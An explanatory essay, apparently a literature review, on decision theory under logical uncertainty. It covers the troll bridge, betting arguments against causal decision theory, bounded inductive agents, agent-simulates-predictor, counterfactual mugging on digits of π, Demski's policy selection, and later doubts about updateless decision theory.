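A commenter noticed a gap in the argument for agents with limited computing power. If "provable" means provable in Peano arithmetic, an agent might cross for a good reason, namely that it hasn't yet found the proof of L. If "provable" means that the agent's own limited search finds a proof, the ordinary form of Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Demski answered that Critch's version of the theorem for proofs of limited length should fill the gap but needs extra assumptions, because a limited search might not find the right proof.

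So an agent may cross until it finds the proof. To keep crossing after it has had time to look for it, the agent has to give up something the argument uses.

| What the agent gives up | Why it can then cross | The cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Certainty about what it has proved** | A proof of L no longer fixes its expectations | It can lose bets on statements that it has already proved |
| **The chicken rule and exploration** | It no longer crosses for the reasons the troll punishes | Spurious proofs become a danger again |
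| **Searching for this kind of proof** | It never becomes certain of L | It has to know in advance which lines of thought to avoid |
| **Evaluating actions by conditional probability** | A proof of L no longer fixes the value of crossing | It needs another source for these values |

Demski considers it unprincipled for an agent to be lax about proofs only where that helps. He also doesn't think an agent can safely decide to stop thinking. The proof of L is short and an agent's early beliefs are usually poor, so an agent that stopped before finding the proof would also stop before its other beliefs were any good.

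### Whether refusing to cross is a mistake

One commenter's paraphrase makes the agent's reasoning sound sane. The agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It would then have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. The bridge would therefore blow up, so the agent should not cross.

Demski replied with an example from chess. A player can force checkmate in four moves by first putting her queen in danger. She reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so she doesn't make the move. This is a bad argument because she has to work out where the move leads before she can tell whether it is foolish.

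His critic wasn't convinced, arguing that a player who only has evidence that the move works may be right to remember that queen sacrifices usually fail, and that if she can *prove* they fail, her reasoning is sound. Demski accepted that she may use a general rule about queen sacrifices, but he objected to counting the imagined move itself as evidence that she will play badly afterwards.

Another participant distinguished learning from supposing. An onlooker who sees the agent start to cross is right to expect an explosion, but the agent shouldn't use the same inference to decide whether to cross. Demski agreed that this was the problem he had in mind.

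The proof-based agent also had a defender, who argued that anyone reasoning only with Peano arithmetic has to leave open the possibility that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. If the agent's code implies that it won't take an action and it takes that action anyway, then Peano arithmetic really is inconsistent. On this view, the agent has correctly worked out what kind of agent it is. Demski didn't find that absurd, and he thought the verdict on the agent depends almost entirely on whether it is unreasonable for an agent to think that it controls whether its axioms are consistent.

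The case against the probabilistic agent is stronger because this agent can take risks and has no independent reason to think that crossing is foolish. It becomes certain that crossing is foolish only through an argument that relies on its accepting the conclusion. The agent loses 10 on every round without the troll ever having to act, even though it would be safe if it crossed because crossing looked best. This weakens the objection that the troll is unfair for punishing one feature of the agent's design, though Demski allows that the problem may be too hard.

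### Taking money from an agent that doesn't condition

The natural response is to evaluate actions by counterfactual expectations that differ from conditional ones. Demski argues against this too, saying that a bookmaker could take money from such an agent.

His early version uses a problem called Death in Damascus. Death has predicted whether a man will stay in the city or run away, and he will be waiting wherever the man ends up. A causal agent in the man's position thinks it can't affect the prediction. It gives each action a probability of 50%, so it expects a 50% chance of surviving whichever action it considers. The bookmaker then offers two bets.

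1. While the agent is choosing, it can pay 1 for a ticket that returns 3 if it survives. By its causal expectations, the ticket is worth 1.5, so it buys.
2. Just after it acts, and before it learns anything else, the bookmaker offers it 0.5 for a promise to pay 3 if it survives. The agent now conditions on what it has done and is sure that it will die, so it accepts.

If the agent dies, it has paid 1 and received 0.5, for a loss of 0.5. If it somehow survives, it loses the same amount, because the two payments of 3 cancel out.

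A later version is more general. Let E(a) be the agent's expected utility conditional on action *a*, and let C(a) be what it expects if it *were* to take *a*. Suppose that C(a) is greater than E(a). Before the decision, the bookmaker sells the agent a ticket that pays C(a) − U if the agent takes *a*, where U is the utility it then gets, and nothing if it doesn't. The agent values this ticket at

before the decision: P(a) × (C(a) − E(a))

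while considering *a*: C(a) − C(a) = 0

The agent buys the ticket, decides while deliberating that it is worthless, and sells it back for less. If P(a) is 0.5, C(a) is 5 and E(a) is 3, the ticket is worth 1 beforehand. The agent might buy it for 0.2 and sell it for 0.1, so it loses 0.1 whatever it does. If C(a) is smaller than E(a), the bookmaker reverses the bet.

The commenter Diffractor doubted that this works in general. He imagined an agent choosing between a left path worth 0 and a right path worth −10. The agent would go right only if a cosmic ray scrambled its circuits, which would lower its payoff by another 1,000. So E(right) is −1,010, but C(right) is only −10. He reasoned that the bookmaker can profit from this difference only by getting the agent to go right. But if the bet on the right path is large enough, going right becomes the sensible choice and is no longer a sign of a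 cosmic ray, so the difference disappears.

Demski answered by making the bets too small to affect the decision. Suppose a cosmic ray has a probability of one in a million. Before the decision, the agent pays a millionth of a unit for a ticket that returns 2 units if it both goes right and is hit by a ray. During the decision, it accepts a tenth of a millionth of a unit for a promise to pay 2 units in the same event. The two payouts cancel, so the agent loses nine tenths of a millionth of a unit whatever happens.

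Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) make a similar argument in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. In one scenario, a causal agent loses money in expectation on a single choice. Another extends this to a guaranteed loss over several choices.

Demski's argument makes assumptions that an opponent can reject. The agent must treat the early bet as having no influence on its later decision, and it must be unable to stop itself from selling the ticket. More importantly, the action *a* must have a positive probability just before the decision. In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent that knows it will take both boxes gives one-boxing a probability of zero. It agrees with an evidential agent about what two-boxing pays, and there is nothing to bet on for one-boxing.

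One critic asked where the positive probabilities come from if the agent follows a deterministic rule. If they come only from forced exploration, the ticket pays off only when the agent fails to do what it chose. The agent sells the ticket only when its choice goes through, in which case the ticket is worthless, so there is no guaranteed loss. Demski replied that even if this agent escapes the loss, causal decision theory still *advises* it to accept the losing bets. He also thinks agents usually can't be certain of their own actions, for the same reason they can't be certain of other long computations.

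Under this formula, the agent never pays more for the ticket than P(a) times the gap between its two expectations. With a gap of 10, the bookmaker can take almost 5 when P(a) is one half but at most 0.01 when it is one in a thousand, and the loss tends to zero as P(a) does. The argument is therefore a good reason to trust conditional probabilities for actions that the agent might well take, but it gives almost no support in the problematic case, where the agent has nearly ruled the action out.

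### Expectations that agree without being the same

Demski concludes only that the two kinds of expectation should *agree*, which is weaker than saying that an agent should calculate one from the other. He hopes this allows for an agent that crosses the bridge.

Suppose an agent has separate counterfactual expectations of +10 for crossing and 0 for wading, and its conditional expectations are the same. If L were provable, the conditional expectation for crossing would drop to −10, but the counterfactual one needn't change, so the agent might still cross because crossing looks good. The troll would then leave the bridge alone and the agent would get +10. So L's provability no longer implies that L is true, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Since no proof of L appears, the two expectations stay equal and the bookmaker has no difference to exploit.

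The difficulty is to explain why they would agree in the first place. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* considers an agent that learns its counterfactual expectations by playing Newcomb's problem many times, with $10 in the opaque box if a perfect predictor expects one-boxing and $1 in the other. A causal hypothesis treats the prediction as fixed, while a logical hypothesis lets it vary with the agent's choice. If the agent is equally likely to do either, they predict these payoffs:

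| | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal hypothesis** | $5 | $6 |
| **Logical hypothesis** | $10 | $1 |

Whatever the agent does, the logical hypothesis is right about the result. If the market used conditional contracts, traders who believed this hypothesis would make money, because the market would call off their bets on the other action. But counterfactual bets stay in force. When the agent takes one box and gets $10, believers in the causal hypothesis conclude that it would have got $11 by taking both. Nothing refutes them, and the traders who bet that taking both would yield $1 probably never get their money back. Separate counterfactuals protect the agent from the troll, but they bring back the problem that untaken actions are not observed.

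Demski suggests solving this with a new kind of conditional bet. The market would still call off the bet when its condition is false, but the price wouldn't automatically respond to a proof of "if A then B". This would mean giving up the usual formula for conditional probability even where it doesn't divide by zero. He hadn't worked out a theory of this kind.

### Learning what choices are worth

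*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids both kinds of expectation. Its agent faces a sequence of decisions. In each one, the agent chooses an option, estimates that option's reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the reward. The theory doesn't define what reward the other options would have given.

The agent gets its ideas from a set of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within a certain time. For each decision, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* meets two conditions:

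- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent tests it by following its recommendations. On these tests, the rewards must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

In the earlier choice between $5 and $10, with rewards of 0.5 and 1, the hypothesis "take the $10 and get 1" is correct whenever the agent tests it, so it never accumulates a shortfall. The agent can therefore reject it only finitely many times. After that, the agent's estimate must be 1, and to avoid overestimating, it must take the $10 almost every time. A rich trader can no longer prevent the agent from learning the reward for taking the $10.

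Oesterheld and colleagues show that such agents exist by constructing one that holds an auction before each decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its total wealth. The winner makes the choice, pays its bid and collects the actual reward. Every hypothesis also receives small allowances that add up to an infinite amount over time, so even one with a bad record can eventually bid again, but the average amount handed out per round shrinks to zero. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers.

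This auction has no separate exploration step, because the winning hypothesis is also the one being tested. This helps on the version of the troll's bridge where the troll acts only if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the hypothesis "cross and get +10" always delivers the reward it promises, once rewards are rescaled, so the agent learns to cross. A hypothesis that relies on the proof of L can promise only the value of wading and loses the auction.

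The agent also learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and Oesterheld and colleagues say that it generally agrees with evidential decision theory in such cases. It can also handle an offer designed to defeat prediction. One option gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew the value of both options would always want the one it wasn't going to choose, which is a contradiction. The learning agent gets 0 every time it takes the second option, so it learns to choose the first.

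These guarantees hold only in the long run, as they do for logical inductors, and the agent still has to try options that might be disastrous. It also learns rewards, not what other programs output, so it can learn to take one box without having any belief about the predictor.

Two exact copies with the same inputs are guaranteed to learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. They always make the same choice, so the prediction "cooperate and get 2" is always correct. Meulemans and colleagues' agents, by contrast, can stay stuck in mutual defection because they may never test their beliefs about cooperating.

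When the two agents are not copies, many outcomes are possible. A player in this game can guarantee itself 1 by defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any pattern of play that gives both players more than they can guarantee themselves, some pair of these agents converges to a pattern arbitrarily close to it. Constant cooperation is such a pattern, because it gives each player 2. Each agent tries to maximise only its current reward, so it doesn't cooperate to avoid later punishment. Some standard learning methods necessarily end in defection in this game.

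Cooperation lasts only if hypotheses that recommend defecting fail their tests. If the other player cooperates with frequency q on the rounds when the agent tests defection, defecting earns 1 + 2q on average. The agent can keep rejecting every promise above 2 only if q is at most about 1/2, the same threshold as before, since p is close to 1. The two agents' defections therefore have to coincide on at least about half of these rounds. If they test defection rarely and at unrelated times, q is close to 1, defecting earns nearly 3, and cooperation breaks down, as it did against the imitator. The theorem also allows an outcome in which both agents defect on 99% of rounds and both cooperate on the rest, earning an average of 1.01 each.

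## Whether the correlation survives when the agent can compute more

The two calculators are correlated for the engineer only until she does the multiplication. Similarly, once an agent is certain what its opponent will do, p and q are both 0 (if the opponent will defect) or both 1 (if it will cooperate), so p − q is zero and the agent defects. Extra computing time makes an agent's beliefs more accurate, and a theory of logical uncertainty is supposed to do the same, so either could destroy the correlation that made cooperation worthwhile. This also applies to the small example based on Meulemans and colleagues' 2025 theory, where the two choices are correlated only while the agent doesn't know which universe it is in.

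### A dilemma played in turn

Wei Dai raised the problem in 2009. Two agents that are similar but not identical play the prisoner's dilemma once, and the second player sees the first player's move before choosing its own. If the second player updates on what it sees, its choice is no longer evidence about that move, so it defects. An updateless second player evaluates its possible replies using its prior instead. It may then prefer to cooperate if the first player does, because a first player that expects this will cooperate and both will get a payoff of 2, rather than the 1 they get when the first player expects defection and defects.

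Now suppose the second player has enough computing power to simulate the first. It can then calculate the first player's move without observing it. Whatever that move is, the second player gets 1 more by defecting, so it defects. The first player expects this and defects too. Updateless decision theory stops the agent from updating on what it observes, but not on what it calculates.

Dai said that whether this happens depends on the mathematical intuition module. A module built to be as accurate as possible will run the full simulation whenever it can. The agent might do better if the module stopped earlier, but Dai's algorithm optimises only the agent's output, not how much computing the module does.

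Vladimir Nesov asked why the second player would provoke mutual defection. He thought exact simulation was a poor method, since a program can prove general facts about another program without running it. He added that the first player's move might depend on the second player's, in which case analysing it would give a function instead of a definite answer. Dai replied that the second player has no choice about what its module does, and that with more computing power it can keep simulating until the first player runs out of time and has to move. He also argued that simulation can't simply be forbidden, because an agent that can simulate its opponent in rock-paper-scissors clearly should.

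Another participant wondered how the weaker player could predict what the stronger one would do. The weaker player can't run the stronger one's program, but it may not need to. It can reason that any player able to simulate it will do so, conclude that the two moves are uncorrelated, and defect.

### A predictor that the agent can simulate

Gary Drescher used this kind of reasoning in a version of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor". The agent can simulate the predictor in full, while the predictor relies only on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power.

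Before the agent runs the simulation, its choice is evidence about the prediction, which favours taking one box. Afterwards, the agent knows whether the large box is full, and taking both boxes earns $1,000 more either way.

The predictor can follow this argument without knowing the details of the agent's program. It concludes that the agent will take both boxes, so it leaves the large one empty. The agent's simulation correctly shows this, and the agent collects $1,000. An agent that would take only the large box whatever its simulation showed would have collected $1 million, provided the predictor could tell that it would do so.

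One objection in the discussion was that the problem assumes the predictor is both right and wrong, but it is right, since it predicts two boxes and the agent takes two. Someone else argued that while the agent is undecided, its simulation should also leave the prediction open, and that knowing exactly how the predictor works should make the agent more confident in its accuracy and so more inclined to take one box. That is good advice for an agent that only studies the predictor's method. If the agent also runs the simulation to the end, it gets a definite answer, and conditioning on its own choice no longer changes the probability of that answer.

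*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives two formal versions, and the correlation survives in only one of them. Both use Peano arithmetic and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC can prove that everything provable in Peano arithmetic is true. In both versions, the agent searches for proofs, starting with the best payoff and working down to the worst, as Soares and Fallenstein's agent does.

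| The agent searches | The predictor searches | The agent takes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ZFC proofs up to a fixed length** | All proofs in Peano arithmetic | One box | $1,000,000 |
| **All proofs in Peano arithmetic** | ZFC proofs up to a fixed length | Both boxes | $1,000 |

In the top row, the agent has stronger axioms but less computing power. It can't run the predictor to the end, but it can prove that the predictor fills the box if and only if the agent takes one box. If Peano arithmetic proves that the agent takes one box, then the agent does, because ZFC proves that Peano arithmetic is sound. Conversely, if the agent takes one box, Peano arithmetic can prove it by tracing the agent's program step by step. The agent therefore finds a proof that taking one box yields $1,000,000.

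In the bottom row, the agent has enough computing power to compute the prediction, but its axioms are too weak to prove that the predictor is reliable. If the prediction is "one box", the agent proves that taking both leads to $1,001,000 and takes both. If the prediction is "both", it proves that taking both leads to $1,000, finds no proof of a better outcome, and takes both. The predictor can prove that the agent will take both, so it leaves the box empty.

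The reasoning of the agent in the bottom row is lopsided, because it can prove that one-boxing leads to $0 but can't prove that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000. One could still defend this agent, since its axioms don't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent. The agent in the top row does better because it knows that the prediction matches its choice without knowing what the prediction is.

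Demski points out that a logical inductor that runs for long enough learns to trust the results of stronger axioms, so giving it more computing time has much the same effect as giving it stronger axioms. An agent that reasons this way can't for long keep knowledge that its predictor is reliable separate from knowledge of what it predicted. If the agent runs longer than the predictor, it will know both.

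### Paying Omega over a digit of π

The problem can arise without the agent knowing another agent's output, as counterfactual mugging shows. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov replaced Omega's coin with a digit of π. If the 10,000th digit is even, Omega asks for $100. If it is odd, Omega gives the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid if the digit had been even.

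An agent that hasn't calculated the digit gives each case a probability of one half, as with the coin, so it would commit to paying. But if it then calculates the digit and gets an even number, paying just loses it $100.

The problem specifies that Omega checks what the agent does after calculating that the digit is even. One contributor to the 2009 discussion thought the agent could win whether the digit is even or odd, by refusing when it calculates that the digit is even and paying when it calculates that it is odd. This strategy relies on Omega checking what the agent does after finding an odd digit instead. If the digit is odd, the agent that Omega simulates calculates that it is odd and pays, so Omega rewards the real agent.

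Omega may not be able to check anything else. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argued that if the digit is odd, there is no fact about what the agent would do after verifying that it is even, because any working verification would show that it is odd. Omega could lie to an agent that doesn't check the digit. For an agent that does, Omega might have to suppose that the checking procedure malfunctioned, but then it would be asking what the agent would do if it doubted its own arithmetic.

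When the problem uses a coin, Omega can run the agent's program on the input "heads" even if the coin landed tails. Omega can't do the same with a digit of π that the agent calculates for itself, because the digit isn't an input. Omega has to reason from a false statement about π, so the problem requires a logical counterfactual even before the agent considers its own output.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* also raises a more disturbing consequence. An agent that is willing to bet on digits of π and doesn't want to regret its later decisions seems to need a "logical prior" that it never updates. It would then have to keep paying Omega even when the answer was as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. With these payoffs, paying is worthwhile whenever the prior probability that Omega asks for money is below 10,000/10,100, or about 99%. A reasoner that hadn't yet done any mathematics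 might well assign "2 + 2 = 4" a lower probability than that.

Nobody knew what such a prior should look like. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes one attempt, which gives every complete theory a "quality" equal to the probability that it passes a randomly chosen test of consistency. A fully consistent theory has a quality of 1, and a theory with a few contradictions can have a quality close to 1. The quality of a statement is that of the best theory containing it, so a false claim about π can have a quality above zero. The attempt ran into trouble when Omega had to work out what the agent would do if the digit were different.

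### Why a logical inductor can't go back to its prior

The obvious remedy is for the agent to be updateless about mathematics as well as observations. It would choose a policy using the probabilities it had before a calculation, then follow that policy whatever the result. Scott Garrabrant called the lack of a way to do this the second major obstacle to a decision theory based on logical inductors. The first was that the agent does not observe actions it doesn't take.

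In his example, an agent can take $5 or $10. The agent knows a random bit that a much more powerful predictor doesn't. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets $100 times the predictor's probability that the agent would take the $5 if the bit were 0.

The best policy is to take $5 when the bit is 0 and $10 when it is 1. This earns $5 in one case and $110 in the other, an average of $57.50. But an agent that reasons from the bit it knows always takes the $10, so it earns only $10. If the bit is 0, there is no bonus to gain. If it is 1, the agent can no longer influence what it would have done if the bit had been 0. Exploration doesn't cause this loss, because this predictor can foresee when the agent will explore.

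Garrabrant thought the problem was common, despite the artificial set-up. Someone with no secret to hide may still refuse to answer a question, even if refusing hurts them socially, so that refusing won't reveal when they do have one. Poker players face the same issue whenever they decide how to play a hand without revealing it. He also worried that an agent that didn't yet know the bit would want to replace its decision theory with one that sometimes takes the $5.

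An ordinary Bayesian can solve this by returning to her prior. Her later beliefs are her prior conditioned on what she has learned, so the prior still assigns probabilities to everything she might have learned instead. But a logical inductor's prices on day 1,000 are not its day-1 prices conditioned on later proofs. The early prices are mostly inaccurate, and they change as traders make and lose money.

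Garrabrant mentioned universal inductors as an attempt to provide a usable prior, but said they don't work for this purpose. A universal inductor is roughly a logical inductor that is given no theorems and whose beliefs must form a proper probability distribution at every stage. Researchers who worked through what a universal inductor does when a digit of π decides the mugging became less confident that complete updatelessness is possible. Demski and Garrabrant list "logical updatelessness" as a major open problem, because it would have to combine Dai's very Bayesian theory with much less Bayesian reasoning about mathematics.

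### Letting an early stage choose the policy

Demski's proposal in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) is a partial version of updatelessness. To make a decision on day n, the agent follows these steps:

1. It runs a logical inductor up to an earlier day, f(n).
2. It considers a set of policies. Each is a program that takes the market's day-n prices as input and returns an action.
3. It picks the policy with the highest expected utility according to the prices on day f(n).
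4. It runs the inductor on to day n and does what the policy says.

Suppose the agent picks its policy on day 1,000, the predictor runs its own inductor until day 10,000, and the agent acts on day 1,000,000. The predictor has enough time to reproduce the choice of policy. But on day 1,000 the agent doesn't yet know the prediction, so its probabilities still link a full box to a policy of taking one box, and it picks that policy. By the time it acts, it has worked out what is in the box, but it follows the policy and takes one box anyway.

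The agent does as well as the predictor's rule allows. If the predictor fills the box for any agent with at least a 95% chance of taking one box, the best policy is to take one box with a probability just above 95%, which is worth about $1,000,050 on average. If the predictor instead puts in money in proportion to its confidence that the agent will take one box, the best policy is to always take one box.

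The same reasoning applies to the problem with the digit of π. If the digit is too hard for the early market to work out, paying Omega has the higher expected value, so the agent adopts that policy and keeps to it after calculating the digit. The early market also explores, which lets it learn to take $10 instead of $5. A predictor that runs longer can foresee this exploration, unlike the imitator that couldn't tell when the agent would defect. An agent using policy selection also refuses to pay in problems like the stock-trading scandal.

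In another of Demski's examples, a creator examines an agent's code and runs it only if the agent will predictably plant flowers. Planting them is somewhat bad for the agent, but not as bad as never existing. Once the agent knows it exists, it has no reason to plant them, but it will choose to if it picks its policy at an early stage, before it knows this. This remedy fails if the axioms include facts about the agent from the start, because the agent can then infer that it exists before it picks a policy.

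Demski was less sure about the prisoner's dilemma. He suggested that an agent might cooperate with a probability slightly higher than the probability it gives to the other's cooperation. To see the appeal, suppose the agent matches the other player's probability c exactly, with independent random choices. With the payoffs used earlier, the other player expects

c × 2c + (1 − c) × (3c + 1 − c) = 1 + c

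so it does best by always cooperating. Two agents that merely match each other could stay at any c, and the small increase pushes them upwards. But this isn't an equilibrium. If the agent always adds 0.05, the other player can cooperate 95% of the time, get cooperation every time, and earn 2.05.

Policy selection doesn't make the agent cross the troll's bridge. Demski was fairly sure that as long as f(n) keeps growing, the early market will eventually find the proof that crossing is bad.

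### How early is early enough

Someone has to choose f so that the early stage knows enough mathematics to have sensible beliefs about what its policies lead to, but does not yet know the facts it would be better off ignoring. If f grows more slowly, the agent will pay Omega over easier digits, but it will also take crazier possibilities seriously and need longer to learn good policies. Demski called policy selection "just a dirty trick which doesn't provide any insight", though he thought it solved more problems at once than any other trick available.

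Choosing which policies to consider is another difficulty. If a policy can depend on k yes-or-no beliefs and choose between two actions, there are 2^(2^k) policies, which is 16 for two beliefs and more than four billion for five. A weak early market can't evaluate that many, and if it tries, the policy that looks best will probably be one it has overestimated. In *Predictable Exploration*, a forerunner of the proposal, Demski thought an agent could gain a lot from policies that depend on a few key beliefs, but he wasn't sure how to choose a sensible set.

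Stuart Armstrong asked why the agent couldn't just look for muggings at the very beginning and decide then how to respond. Demski answered that the agent's beliefs at that point are too poor for it to recognise one. Richard Ngo later suggested having the agent decide at an even earlier stage, f(f(n)), how to use the stage at f(n). Martín Soto thought that extra levels might help in particular cases, but that the same trade-off would return, because the agent would make sillier decisions at the earliest stage. He considered the general problem "fundamentally unsolvable" because an agent would have to know already which information to update on, and it could find that out only by thinking, which is a form of updating.

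Demski replied to Ngo that it would be better to respect human intuitions about what to be updateless about. Too much updatelessness could give control of an AI to beings we don't think exist, because the AI takes their possible existence seriously at an early stage, when it knows little. With too little, the AI could lose the benefits of cooperating with agents elsewhere. Soto also thought researchers would have to look at the human prior instead of searching for a solution with general proofs.

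Policy selection gives Dai's view considerable support, because it uses only conditional probabilities from a theory of logical uncertainty, with no causal graph of computations. Demski thought that conditioning was all an agent would ever have. In his view, going back to an earlier stage recovers most of what people want from counterfactuals, but each stage gives a different picture of what depends on the agent's choice, and none of them is the correct one. An agent choosing by accuracy alone would always use the latest stage, so the reason to use an earlier one has to come from somewhere else. This is a problem for the view that better mathematical beliefs are enough.

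### Repeated games between stages of reasoning

Demski also described these problems as repeated games between earlier and later stages of reasoning. A chess player imagines moving her bishop, sees that she would lose a few moves later, and leaves it where it is. Her real move depends on the imagined game, so the imagined game comes earlier in what Demski called "logical time". He meant logical time as an informal aid to thought, not something to formalise.

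An agent facing a one-off prisoner's dilemma can likewise look at smaller versions of it, including the same game between players who have had less time to think. It can then play tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. Here the previous move is what the other player does with slightly less thinking. If both players cooperate at the simplest stage and copy each other from there, they also cooperate in the real game. If one player's program would defect after thinking for long enough, the other can see this at a later stage and defect too.

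This explains how a weak predictor can foresee a stronger agent's choice. The predictor learns from simpler versions of the agent in similar situations. If the agent settles into a reliable pattern, the predictor can learn that pattern with far less computing. It can still be wrong, because the agent's final choice adds some information. Since predictors learn from the agent's pattern, an agent that considers only the payoff from its present decision teaches them to expect that behavior, and does worse even in the present decision.

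Almost any outcome is possible in repeated games, including nearly constant defection, and learning how the other player behaves is hard to separate from teaching it to behave differently. In one discussion, a participant said that in a repeated Newcomb's problem, an agent with little concern for the future *should* take both boxes. If doing so gains the agent $1,000 now but loses it $1,000,000 in the next round, this applies to an agent that values the next round less than a thousandth as much as the present one. The reply was that such an agent would be inconsistent over time, because it would want to bind itself in advance. Stages of reasoning also differ from real rounds in that nobody receives the payoffs of the imagined games. Another participant asked whether two agents would have any reason to imagine the same series of simpler games.

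They may also disagree about who should go first. An agent that wants to predict another needs to be later in logical time, but in some games the earlier agent does better. In Slepnev's game of writing down numbers, the human who writes 9 does better than the agent that simulates him. If two agents both notice this and commit to 9 before simulating each other, both get nothing. This is a commitment race, in which each side gains by committing before it has thought about what the other will do. Policy selection doesn't prevent it. Demski expected the results of games to change dramatically if the players chose different values of f.

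One contributor pointed out that instances of the same agent may have different amounts of computing time in different situations, so they no longer make quite the same decision, and the designer has to add a way to track how much each one has calculated. *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* raises a similar issue for parties bargaining over an AI's goals. They could agree now on how much weight the AI should give to each party's goals, but further mathematics may show that those weights were wrong. They could instead let the AI set the weights later, when it knows more, or bargain as though they knew even less mathematics than they do.

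By 2019 Demski had become more pessimistic. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, he wrote that updateless decision theory lacks the concepts needed for coordination between agents. People had hoped that updateless agents would cooperate because each would treat its own cooperation as evidence of the other's, or would choose policies that rewarded cooperation. He no longer thought this worked without further conceptual breakthroughs, and he linked the failure to the theory's trouble with logical uncertainty.

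Dai came to a similar view of his own theory in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), where he was no longer sure that it was even on the right track. He wrote that commitment races extend into logical time, and that it isn't clear how to make the most obvious form of logical updatelessness work. He left open how to define logical conditionals and counterfactuals, and whether any definition would lead to reasonable decisions. Updateless decision theory also assumes that an agent has its own source code, so that its correlations with other agents become well-defined mathematical problems. Dai didn't know how people, who don't have their own source code, should reason about such correlations. He had mostly stopped working on decision theory by then, but as far as he knew, nobody had definitively solved any of these problems.
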